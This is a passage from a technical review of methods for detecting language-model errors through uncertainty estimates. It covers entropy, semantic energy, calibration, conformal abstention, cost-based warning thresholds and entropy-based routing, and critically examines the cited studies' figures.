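On some questions, wrong answers have lower entropy than correct ones. Mason and Anand gave four instruction-tuned models 100 questions with known answers and 100 that invited invention, such as questions about nonexistent people or papers. Average token entropy was generally higher for the second kind and separated the two with an AUROC of 0.757 overall. For citations, however, invented references had lower entropy than real ones.

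Mason and Anand explain that a model can easily produce a plausible-looking reference, with a common surname and a recent year, while a real reference requires details the model may have learned only partly. This is plausible but incomplete, because many surnames could fit an invented reference equally well, which would raise the entropy. The reversal also counts against their broader argument that ordinary training ties entropy to correctness. They accept that entropy measures how confidently a model generates text, and that this confidence can fail to match whether the text is true.

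Entropy can still help detect errors when it tends to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. If its AUROC on citations were 0.3, reversing the score would give 0.7. But this would work only if the software recognised citation questions and the pattern held for the model in use. Looking up the reference is more direct. When Mason and Anand had the system check 30% of its outputs, choosing them by entropy raised accuracy from 75.8% to 90.2%, and adding a lookup for citations raised it to 91.8%. With only 10% of outputs checked, accuracy was slightly lower with the lookup than with entropy alone (81.1% against 81.7%).

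A model trained to decline unanswerable questions may write "I don't know" with almost no entropy, so by this measure the refusal looks the same as an answer stating a well-known fact. Mason and Anand expect entropy to become less useful as models learn to decline more often.

How much this matters depends on what the score is for. If a model has zero entropy on every question and declines all the unanswerable ones, entropy can't be used to identify them, but the user receives no invented answers. A confident refusal is harmful when the model could have answered the question. Software can avoid most of the confusion by detecting refusals before it computes a score, much as Farquhar and colleagues did for biographies.

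### Using scores from before softmax

Softmax discards some information that might help detect low-entropy errors. Adding the same number to every token's score, or logit, leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, logits of 5, 2 and 1 give the same distribution as 15, 12 and 11. A method that uses the logits can therefore distinguish two questions that produce identical distributions.

Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, build a score on this. As in semantic entropy, they draw $n$ answers to a question and group them by meaning. They define a token's energy as its negative logit, by analogy with physics, where low-energy states are more stable. For a group $C$, where answer $i$ has $T_i$ tokens and $z_{i,t}$ is the logit of its token $t$, the uncertainty is

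$$U(C) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in C} \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} (-z_{i,t})$$

If all five answers agree and their average logit is 20, the uncertainty is −20. If their average logit is 15, the uncertainty rises to −15, although semantic entropy is zero in both cases. If only three of the five agree and their average logit is 20, the uncertainty is −12.

Ma and colleagues tested the score on Qwen3-8B and Baidu's ERNIE-21B-A3B, using TriviaQA and a Chinese version of SimpleQA. The last two columns of the table cover only questions whose sampled answers all had the same meaning. The error rates in those columns come from the area under the precision-recall curve, which equals the share of right answers when a score is constant.

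| | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, energy | Wrong when all agree | AUROC, energy, when all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, Chinese SimpleQA | 0.716 | 0.761 | 44% | 0.667 |
| Qwen3, TriviaQA | 0.696 | 0.748 | 25% | 0.621 |
| ERNIE, Chinese SimpleQA | 0.774 | 0.802 | 23% | 0.589 |
| ERNIE, TriviaQA | 0.751 | 0.810 | 14% | 0.658 |

Complete agreement was therefore far from a guarantee of correctness. On these questions, semantic entropy can't do better than chance. Energy had an average AUROC of 0.634, which is a real improvement, but a user relying on it would still miss many of the errors.

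The results don't show that the discarded information is what helps. A token's logit is the sum of two parts:

$$z_t = \ln p_t + \ln \sum_v e^{z_v}$$

The first part is the token's log-probability, which perplexity already uses. Softmax discards only the second part. Even when all the answers to a question have the same meaning, their token probabilities can differ from one question to the next, so perplexity might also have done better than chance. Ma and colleagues used semantic entropy as their baseline, but a comparison with average log-probability on the same questions would show how much the second part adds.

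The method also depends on a quantity that training doesn't control. Suppose all five answers to one question agree, with an average logit of 15, while three of five agree on another, with an average of 20. Their uncertainties are −15 and −12, so the first looks safer. Lowering all the model's logits by 10 wouldn't change any probability, but the uncertainties would become −5 and −6, and the second question would look safer. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the training loss doesn't fix the level of the logits, which behave like energies only because of how developers initialise and regularise the network.

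### Whether entropy measures only randomness

The results of Ma and colleagues indicate that semantic entropy captures some of what a model doesn't know. This contradicts their justification for their method, that semantic entropy reflects only aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness inherent in a task. On trivia questions, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.70 to 0.77. Most trivia questions have one right answer and therefore little inherent randomness, so if semantic entropy measured only that randomness, its AUROC should have been close to 0.5.

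Entropy captures missing knowledge when the model spreads its probability across several answers, as *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* describes, but misses it when the model concentrates its probability on one wrong answer. Ma and colleagues identify a real failure, but it affects only part of epistemic uncertainty.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, found that current uncertainty estimators work well on questions without ambiguity but come close to random guessing on ambiguous ones. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Let $p^*$ be the ideal distribution over answers and $p$ the model's. The model's shortfall in knowledge is the extra surprise caused by using $p$ in place of $p^*$:

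$$D = \sum_i p^*_i \ln \frac{p^*_i}{p_i}$$

If a question has one right answer, $p^*$ gives it a probability of 1, so any spread in the model's distribution is a shortfall. But if two answers are equally appropriate, ranking models by lowest entropy can put the worse one first. A model that gives each answer a probability of 0.5 has an entropy of 0.693 nats and no shortfall, while a model that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.056 nats and a shortfall of 1.614 nats.

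### Several right answers and unclear questions

Entropy rises when a question has several right answers, but it often stays low when the question is unclear. Goloburda and colleagues found the same difficulties with other methods. Stated confidence ranked second of 16 methods on questions with a single answer, scoring 0.611, but last on questions with several valid answers, scoring 0.262. Its performance fell sharply for Llama-3.3-70B but remained competitive for GPT-4.1. When the researchers mixed single-answer, multiple-answer and unclear questions, the best method scored 0.426 and semantic entropy scored 0.425.

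Stated confidence worked better when information was missing. When the test mixed clear and unclear questions, stated confidence was the best method for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-14B. These models may therefore have detected that information was missing, even though they answered anyway.

*MAQA* (2024) tested questions with several correct answers and found that they lowered AUROC much more than the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA, an older dataset. Its explanation is that most AmbigQA questions seem to ask for a single answer, so models respond as they would to any other question. This appears to conflict with the near-random results of Tomov and colleagues, but the studies may define ambiguity or grade answers differently. If a correct answer to any reasonable reading of a question is accepted, low entropy on that answer is appropriate. Goloburda and colleagues, by contrast, counted every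 answer to their unclear questions as wrong unless the model asked for clarification.

For questions with several right answers, the total probability of the valid answers would be a better measure than entropy. Goloburda and colleagues cite evidence that the top answer's probability falls as the number of valid answers grows, while the total stays stable. If a model asked to name a desert animal gives four valid answers a probability of 0.24 each and all other answers a combined 0.04, its answer is right 96% of the time despite an entropy of at least 1.499 nats. However, the software has to know which answers are valid to calculate the total.

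### Separating ambiguity from missing knowledge

One way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty is to write several clarified versions of a question and sample answers to each. If $Y$ is the answer and $C$ the clarification, the total entropy splits into

$$H(Y) = H(Y \mid C) + I(Y; C)$$

The first term is the average entropy of the model's answers after the question is clarified. If each clarified question has one right answer, a high value suggests that the model lacks knowledge. The second term, the mutual information, measures how much the answer depends on how the question is interpreted, so a high value suggests ambiguity.

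Suppose someone asks when a club last won the cup, and the club has a men's and a women's team. If the model always answers 1998 for the men and 2015 for the women, the total entropy over the two readings is 0.693 nats, all of it from ambiguity. If it divides its answers evenly between 1998 and 2015 for each team, the total is the same, but all of it comes from missing knowledge. The method can also reveal ambiguity that ordinary sampling misses. If the model always assumes the question is about the men's team and answers 1998, its answers have zero entropy until it is also asked about the women's team.

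The split depends on the quality of the clarifications. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) warns that generated paraphrases, sets of answers and candidate clarifications may each settle on one interpretation, removing the ambiguity before anyone measures it. In the example, if every clarified version mentions the men's team, the second term is zero. The first term also does not detect stable errors, since a model that always gives the same wrong year for each team has no entropy once the question is clear.

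A less demanding approach keeps the usual uncertainty score and adds a separate estimate of how ambiguous the question is. An error predictor can then learn that high entropy is a weaker sign of error when the question is ambiguous. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that adding this estimate improved error prediction for every model, dataset and uncertainty measure it tested. The study tested only uncertainty measures based on meaning, and its models for inferring ambiguity must be trained on questions labeled for ambiguity, which may not exist for a new subject.

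### Sorting errors by rephrasing

Rephrasing a question can also show whether a model is able to answer it at all. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use this to sort wrong answers into three types. They vary the wording, the instructions and the sampling settings without adding any hints:

- A "semantic illusion" is an error for which at least one variant produces the right answer.
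- "Expressed uncertainty" means that no variant produces the right answer, but at least one leads the model to say that it is unsure.
- A "confabulation" is an error for which no variant produces either.

This sense of "confabulation" differs from that of Farquhar and colleagues, who use the word only when the answer changes with irrelevant details. The two senses overlap in some cases and conflict in others. The middle column of the table covers only changes of random seed.

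| What the model does | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gives right and wrong answers to the same prompt | Confabulation when wrong | Semantic illusion |
| Gives a different wrong answer each time | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| Gives the same wrong answer to every variant | Low-entropy error | Confabulation |
| Is always wrong with one wording, right with another | Low-entropy error | Semantic illusion |

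To avoid confusion, Kim and colleagues' confabulations are called persistent errors below, and their semantic illusions recoverable errors.

They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on TriviaQA and SimpleQA. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 62% of the errors were recoverable, 36% were persistent, and 2% fell under expressed uncertainty. When they added an instruction that allowed the model to say "I don't know", the persistent share fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. A question counts as expressed uncertainty if the model admits uncertainty on even one variant, so the model may still have answered confidently most of the time.

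The recoverable group is probably too large, because one lucky guess counts as knowledge. A model with a 5% chance of guessing right on each independent attempt has a 40% chance of at least one right answer in ten attempts, and a 79% chance in thirty. The typical recoverable question got a right answer on only 13% to 17% of its 30 paraphrases. Simhi and colleagues require six right answers out of six, which is much stricter. Kim and colleagues describe the persistent share as an upper bound on missing knowledge, since further variants can only turn persistent errors into recoverable ones.

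Kim and colleagues then compared existing detection and correction methods on the three types, and found that different signals suited different errors:

- What the model says about its own uncertainty worked best for expressed uncertainty and worst for persistent errors.
- Agreement between samples was best for correcting recoverable errors.
- Hidden states were the best uncertainty signal for persistent errors, and detected them more often than recoverable ones.

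The comparison covers only seven methods that use uncertainty, and some belong to more than one group. With the option to say "I don't know", they missed an average of 50% of the persistent errors and 36% of the recoverable ones, but results varied widely, with standard deviations of 34 and 25 percentage points. These miss rates ignore false alarms, so a detector that flags more answers will appear better. Still, the advantage of hidden states on persistent errors agrees with the probe results in *HACK*, which studied a different group of low-entropy errors.

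The detectors gave their highest scores to questions in the expressed-uncertainty group. Kim and colleagues treat this as a failure, because admitting uncertainty isn't hallucinating. That seems too harsh, since the label covers all the variants of a question and the original response may have been a confident wrong answer, in which case a warning would be useful.

Detecting a persistent error is also easier than correcting it. Under the answer-only instructions, the seven methods corrected about 30% of the recoverable errors they flagged but only 4% of the persistent ones. Methods that brought in outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the persistent errors.

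## Turning an entropy value into a warning

Deciding whether to trust an answer with an entropy of 0.8 nats requires knowing how often answers with that entropy are wrong and how much risk is acceptable. Developers need both before a system can use entropy to decide when to warn a user, abstain or start a search.

### Fitting a map from entropy to risk

A developer fits the map from entropy to risk on labelled examples from the intended use.

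Logistic scaling, also called Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters:

$$P(\text{error} \mid H) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + bH)}}$$

Logistic regression can convert an entropy value $H$ into a risk of error, on the assumption that the log-odds of an error rise linearly with entropy, as $a + bH$. With $a = -2$ and $b = 2$, the risk is 12% at zero entropy, 35% at 0.693 nats and 68% at 1.386 nats.

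Isotonic regression assumes only that the risk of error never falls as entropy rises. The software sorts the answers by entropy and merges neighbouring groups whose error rates are in the wrong order. If five groups of equal size have error rates of 5%, 20%, 10%, 50% and 60%, it merges the second and third and gives both a rate of 15%. Isotonic regression can fit any rising curve, but it needs more examples than a method that fits only two parameters.

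Temperature scaling adjusts the model's logits rather than an entropy value. It divides them all by one constant, chosen to make the known right answers as probable as possible. It assumes that the same constant corrects the model's confidence on every question.

A strictly monotone map can repair calibration but leaves AUROC unchanged. Isotonic regression can change AUROC slightly by creating ties. Temperature scaling keeps the order of the options within a question but can reorder questions. Suppose one question has two options at 0.5 each, and another has a top option at 0.45 and eleven others at 0.05 each. At a temperature of 0.5, the first question's top probability stays at 0.5 while the second's rises to 0.88. Such reordering doesn't necessarily help; in tests on image classifiers, *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that temperature scaling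 greatly improved ECE but didn't help the system choose which cases to decline.

The number of labelled answers limits how low an error rate a developer can promise. To be 95% sure that fewer than 5% of low-entropy answers are wrong, the developer needs at least 59 labelled low-entropy answers, all of them correct. For a limit of 1%, the minimum is 299.

### Recalibrating without an answer key

Labels are expensive, so some methods replace them with another signal. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) ask the model each calibration question twice and record whether the answers agree. One pair of answers gives little information about a question, but isotonic regression averages over many pairs with similar scores. Once the calibration map is fitted, the system needs only one answer per question.

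Across 36 combinations of model and dataset, the map reduced the ECE of average token probability from 0.197 to 0.069. It improved calibration but not ranking, as AUROC went from 0.655 to 0.647. The method's guarantee covers agreement between answers, not their correctness.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, use the base model from which developers made the post-trained one. They propose two versions. BaseCal-ReEval gives the finished answer to the base model and averages the probabilities that it assigns to the answer's tokens:

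$$c = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} P_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the question and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens that the post-trained model wrote. BaseCal-Proj avoids running the base model. It uses unlabeled questions to learn a linear map from the post-trained model's final hidden states to the base model's, then applies the base model's output layer to the mapped states. The post-trained model still writes the answer from its own hidden states, so the text doesn't change.

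Tan and colleagues tested both versions on Llama, Qwen and Olmo models with five question sets. The post-trained models' own average token probabilities had a mean ECE of 0.370. BaseCal-Proj reduced this to 0.186 and BaseCal-ReEval to 0.164. Temperature scaling with labels did better, at 0.087. The improvement varied by dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B, BaseCal-ReEval lowered ECE from 0.173 to 0.031 on TriviaQA but still left it at 0.296 on SQuAD, down from 0.526.

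The formula helps explain why ECE can stay high. If a model assigns a probability of 0.997 to each of seven tokens and 0.5 to the one that names the mutation, the average is 0.93, although the answer has only a 50% chance of being right. This can happen even with a well-calibrated base model, because the average of the token probabilities isn't the probability of the answer's meaning.

Tan and colleagues also report that, for Llama, applying temperature scaling fitted on one dataset to another raised its ECE by 0.089 on average, while BaseCal-Proj's ECE did not rise. Adding that increase to temperature scaling's average ECE on the same four datasets gives about 0.15, which is still better than BaseCal-Proj's 0.20. BaseCal is therefore most useful when there are no labels.

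On TriviaQA, answers above any fixed confidence threshold were more accurate with BaseCal-Proj than with the model's own confidence. This doesn't show that BaseCal-Proj ranks answers better, because lowering every confidence value would also make a fixed threshold stricter. Zollo and colleagues found that confidence derived from a base model was poorly calibrated for reasoning models.

### Choosing a threshold from costs

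With a calibrated risk $p$, the threshold depends on the cost of a missed error, $M$, and the cost of a false alarm, $F$. A warning is worthwhile when the expected cost of staying silent is higher, $pM > (1-p)F$, or

$$p > \frac{F}{F + M}$$

If a missed error is three times as bad as a false alarm, the system should warn when the risk of error exceeds 25%. On the logistic curve above, that risk corresponds to an entropy of 0.45 nats. With ten samples, a split of 8 to 2 (0.500 nats) would trigger a warning, but a split of 9 to 1 (0.325 nats) would not.

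If missing an error is nine times as bad as giving a false warning, the threshold falls to a 10% risk of error. But the curve shows a 12% risk even at zero entropy, because the model sometimes gives the same wrong answer in every sample. The system would then have to warn about every answer, so entropy would no longer help it decide.

Some systems have a fixed budget for checks instead of known costs. They can check the 10% of answers with the highest entropy, which requires a good ranking of the answers but not a calibrated estimate of risk. Mason and Anand found that, with budgets of 10%, 20% and 30%, choosing answers by entropy beat text-only methods by 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points.

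### Why accurate models get mostly false alarms

Suppose a warning catches 80% of errors and also flags 20% of right answers. The table shows the results at two error rates:

| Per 1,000 answers | 30% error rate | 3% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 240 of 300 | 24 of 30 |
| Right answers flagged | 140 of 700 | 194 of 970 |
| Warnings that are true | 63% | 11% |
| Errors among unflagged answers | 9.7% | 0.8% |

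At a 3% error rate, a system that abstained after every warning would withhold about eight correct answers for each error it prevented. For 63% of its warnings to be right again while it still caught 80% of errors, it could flag only 1.4% of correct answers instead of 20%.

Better models therefore require either much better detectors or less disruptive responses to a warning. An 11% risk is below the 25% threshold in the earlier example, so it wouldn't justify interrupting the user. It might justify an automatic search, which does little harm when the answer turns out to be right.

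### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal prediction also sets a threshold from labelled examples, but its guarantee doesn't require the model's probabilities to be calibrated. For multiple-choice questions, a common version gives each option a score of 1 minus its probability. The developer collects the scores of the correct options on $n$ questions and takes the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest as the threshold, where $\alpha$ is the accepted failure rate.

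With 99 questions and $\alpha = 0.1$, this is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the system returns every option whose probability is at least 0.15. On a new question, the returned set has at least a 90% chance of containing the right option. A set with several options can serve as a warning.

The 90% coverage is an average over questions, so it may be 99% on easy ones and much lower on hard ones. The guarantee also requires exchangeability, which roughly means that the new question must come from the same source as the calibration questions and the model must process both in the same way.

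Answers to open-ended questions can be worded in too many ways for such a set, so newer methods decide whether to answer at all. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two guarantees for these methods. The first limits the probability that the system answers and is wrong. A system that answers 10% of questions and gets half of those wrong meets a 5% limit. The second limits the error rate among the answers given, which is the rate a user who receives an answer cares about. In this example, it is 50%. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) also aims to control the error rate among accepted answers.

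Even changing a serving setting can break the coverage guarantee. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight small models at four temperatures and three levels of numerical precision. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, they ran the models at temperature 0.5 and 4-bit precision, aiming for 90% coverage. Coverage was 90.2% when they calibrated under the same settings, but averaged 63.9% and fell as low as 50.8% when they calibrated under other settings.

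Changing the temperature can do this. If four options have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the cut-off of 0.15 keeps the option at 0.2. At temperature 0.5, its probability falls to 0.095 and the system drops it. Doula and Mühlhäuser found that the damage varied greatly between models and datasets, and that some mismatches raised coverage. One safe remedy is to calibrate separately for every setting and use the most cautious threshold, though this makes the answer sets larger.

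### Using entropy to route questions

*Beyond the Context Window* (Olufadewa, Adesina and colleagues, 2026) uses an entropy threshold to choose between two ways of answering questions about long documents. Retrieval gives the model only a few relevant passages, which is fast and takes little compute. The alternative is to give a long-context model the full documents. The paper's router starts with retrieval and averages the token entropy over the first 30 tokens of the answer. If the average exceeds 1.2, it discards the partial answer and sends the question to the long-context model. A separate classifier sends questions that need a whole document straight to the long-context model.

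In a study of 2,000 retrieval-based answers about financial filings, 94% of answers with entropy below 0.6 were grounded in the sources, while 72% of those above 1.8 were hallucinated. Of 100 high-entropy failures inspected, 67 came from retrieval, where the top passage was related to the question but factually contradictory. High entropy may therefore indicate bad evidence more often than missing knowledge. The study didn't report a similar inspection of low-entropy failures, where one would expect to find answers that faithfully copy a wrong passage.

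The paper reports a correlation of 0.85 between entropy and hallucination rate, which is surprisingly high for individual answers. If the risk ranged only from 6% to 72%, the correlation with a yes-or-no label couldn't exceed about 0.69. The 0.85 may describe averages over groups of answers, which usually correlate more strongly.

| | LongBench v2 | Infinity-Bench | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
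| Retrieval only | 41.2% | 36.8% | 1.2 s |
| Router | 56.9% | 51.4% | 9.8 s |
| Long context only | 58.4% | 52.1% | 48.5 s |

The router sent 18.2% of questions to the long-context model and cut the average cost per question from $0.082 to $0.024. The 18.2% share is hard to reconcile with the 15.7-point gain on LongBench v2, because the long-context model would have to turn at least 86% of the answers it replaced from wrong to right. It gets only 58.4% of all questions right. At that rate, the gain would be at most 10.6 points, even if every replaced answer had been wrong.

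Direct routing by the classifier doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the average delay of 9.8 seconds is about what we would expect if 18.2% of all questions took the slow route. Either the router picked questions on which the long-context model does unusually well, or one of the reported figures is wrong. I would not rely on a gain of that size without a replication.

Xie and colleagues report a smaller saving from their confidence-based lookups. On TriviaQA, 58% of the lookups were enough to get 95% of the possible gain in accuracy.

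### Moving a threshold elsewhere

Olufadewa and colleagues chose the threshold of 1.2 using 500 questions drawn from the same distribution as their benchmarks, so their results don't show that it would work elsewhere. A suitable threshold depends on the model, the 30-token window, the wording the prompt encourages and the logarithm's base, which they don't state. The paper is also unclear about which model's entropy is measured. Its method uses the model that writes the answer, but its list of components assigns the monitoring to a smaller one. The financial questions included misleading passages designed to raise entropy, so the 94% and 72% may not apply to ordinary questions.

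In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) tested how well thresholds transfer between datasets. They used 500 calibration questions to choose thresholds meant to catch a given share of errors, applied those thresholds to 1,000 TriviaQA questions, and measured how far the share caught was from the target. The table shows the average difference over all targets from 0 to 1.

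| Calibration questions | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, Llama-3-8B | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| P(True), Llama-3-8B | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| Stated confidence, Llama-3-8B | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |
| Semantic entropy, GPT-4o-mini | 0.060 | 0.029 | 0.045 |
| P(True), GPT-4o-mini | 0.123 | 0.163 | 0.200 |

Semantic entropy was one of only three methods out of 19 whose thresholds transferred well in every setting. However, this test measures only the share of errors caught. A threshold can still catch 80% of errors on a new dataset while flagging many more right answers. Even if the shares of errors and right answers flagged both stay the same, a flagged answer is less likely to be wrong when errors are rarer.

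A map from scores to confidence can transfer badly between datasets too. Zollo and colleagues found that recalibrating token probabilities with a map fitted on the same mathematics dataset lowered their ECE from 0.102 to 0.045. A map fitted on a different mathematics dataset raised it from 0.101 to 0.140.

Bakman and colleagues found that typing errors and earlier conversation rarely hurt uncertainty methods much, but an instruction to be confident and avoid hesitation made several of them worse at ranking answers. An operator who adds such a line to a system prompt should test the warning again.

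Simhi and colleagues found more high-certainty errors in Mistral when they sampled at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) found that detection generally worked best at temperatures of about 0.5 to 1.0 and much worse at the extremes. Neither result supports reusing a threshold chosen at one temperature when sampling at another.

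Direct tests of moving an entropy threshold from one model to another are harder to find. Reusing a threshold this way would probably often fail. Liu found that post-trained models differ greatly in how often all their samples agree, so the same threshold would flag very different shares of their answers.

### Access to token probabilities

Whether a commercial model returns log-probabilities depends on the model and its settings. On OpenAI's forum, *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* includes a working request for the 20 most likely tokens from GPT-4.1 nano, which isn't a reasoning model. A user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* writes that no OpenAI reasoning model has provided them since o1-preview. According to the January 2026 thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 return them with reasoning switched off, unless the developer also requires output in a fixed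 data format.

*Get logprobs at output token level*, a thread on Google's forum, quotes an error message saying that Gemini 2.0 Flash doesn't support logprobs. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin asked about logprobs in Google's OpenAI-compatible interface and was told that it did not yet support them for Gemini.

These are forum posts about older models, not current provider documentation, so they may not reflect what the newest models offer in late 2026. Anyone who wants to use token entropy should send a test request to the exact model, with the reasoning and format settings they plan to use. Open-weight models don't have this problem because whoever runs them can read every probability and hidden state.

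A list of 20 tokens also gives only a partial entropy. If those tokens have a total probability of 0.95, the remaining 0.05 could add as much as 0.73 nats in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. A threshold set on full distributions therefore may not suit an interface that returns only part of each distribution.

### Computation and delay

A forward pass is one run of the model over its input. Generating a 200-token answer takes about 200 passes, one after another, but processing a finished answer takes only one. BaseCal-ReEval is therefore much faster than generating another answer, although the operator also has to keep the base model in memory.

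| Signal | Access needed | Extra computation | Earliest warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the prompt | Hidden states | Almost none | Before the first token |
| Token entropy | Token probabilities | Almost none | At each token |
| BaseCal-Proj | Hidden states and base model's output layer | A small calculation per token | After the answer |
| BaseCal-ReEval | Base model | One pass | After the answer |
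| P(True) | Token probabilities | One pass | After the answer |
| Stated confidence | Text | A few tokens, or more reasoning | After the answer |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | Text | About 2,000 passes, plus comparisons | After all samples |

The last row assumes answers of 200 tokens. A system can generate the ten samples in parallel, so the delay may be little more than the time for one answer plus the comparisons, but it still has to generate all ten. A reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens per answer needs correspondingly more computation.

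One compromise is to use a method that needs little computation on some questions and a more demanding one on the rest. Cherif tried this with small models, sending 40% of questions to a classifier that needs no extra answers and the rest to methods that generate several answers per question. This reduced average computation by a factor of about 1.7 compared with using the best method every time, but AUROC fell from 0.688 to 0.634.
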